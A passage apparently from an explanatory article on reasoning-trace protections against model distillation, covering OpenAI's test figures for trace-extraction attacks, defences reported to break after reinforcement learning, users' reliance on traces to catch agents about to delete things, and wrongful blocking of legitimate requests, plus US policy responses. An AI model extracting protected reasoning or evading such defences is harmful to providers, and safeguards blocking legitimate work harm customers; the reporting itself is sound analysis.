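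OpenAI says its latest protections work much better than earlier ones. In its tests, attempts to extract the reasoning behind earlier questions succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra's original protections but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra's. OpenAI ran the tests itself and used AI models as the attackers, so the figures may not predict how often determined people would succeed. Researchers have found existing defences incomplete, and *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* reports that some stop working once the student model is trained with reinforcement learning.

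The main argument against hiding reasoning traces is that users need them to catch mistakes. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, writes that customers pay for these tokens and that a trace often shows the first sign of an agent going wrong. A customer who reads in the trace that an agent is about to delete something might stop it in time. O'Shei accepts that traces are not always reliable, but even an imperfect warning is better than discovering the damage afterwards.

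Protection also has practical drawbacks. 日本時事新聞 reports that some developers have to redesign their programs for OpenAI's new models, or the models may discard earlier reasoning and redo it, which takes more time and money and can make answers worse. Anthropic introduced similar measures in October 2026 and said they wrongly blocked fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. At a million legitimate requests a day, that could mean nearly 1,000 wrongly blocked each day. Anthropic charges for blocked requests. OpenAI's post gives no comparable error rate.

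Summaries of reasoning traces are a compromise, but a customer can't check whether a summary left out the important part. A provider could also monitor the full traces itself or let an independent auditor read them under a confidentiality agreement. Either would help find systematic problems without giving rivals training data. Customers still couldn't examine the full trace behind a particular decision, and those who need to may prefer an open-weight model that shows it.

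### The US response and its critics

The US government largely accepted the companies' account in 2026. On 23 April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios issued a memo alleging deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns, mainly from China, to distill American models. "These coordinated campaigns systematically extract capabilities from American AI models," he wrote, according to ASIS. The memo also outlined plans to help companies defend themselves and to hold the foreign groups accountable.

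A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved H.R. 8283, a bill that would direct the government to identify, punish and deter such campaigns. In July, Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned that some activities could amount to intellectual property theft. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments. In September, American authorities publicly accused six Chinese companies.

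In her 22 April *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) agreed that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies. But Toner, who leads a policy research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, thought it unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they had kept pace. Distillation can speed up parts of training but can't copy a whole model. She also warned that focusing too narrowly on distillation could distract from hacking and insider theft, and that aggressive blocking would affect legitimate customers.

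CNAS takes the opposite view of the stakes, arguing that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market would not run such large campaigns without benefiting from them. That is a good reason to think the data has some value, but it doesn't show how much. CNAS explains that nobody outside the companies can measure this, because a direct test would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have.

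Comparing benchmark scores doesn't settle whether a model's reasoning was copied. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than on abstract puzzles. This pattern would appear if their developers had copied the skills that are easiest to extract, but also if they had concentrated on the most profitable skills.

Washington announced further limits on chip exports to China in November. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That forecast is about computing power, so it can't show how much Moonshot depends on other companies' outputs.
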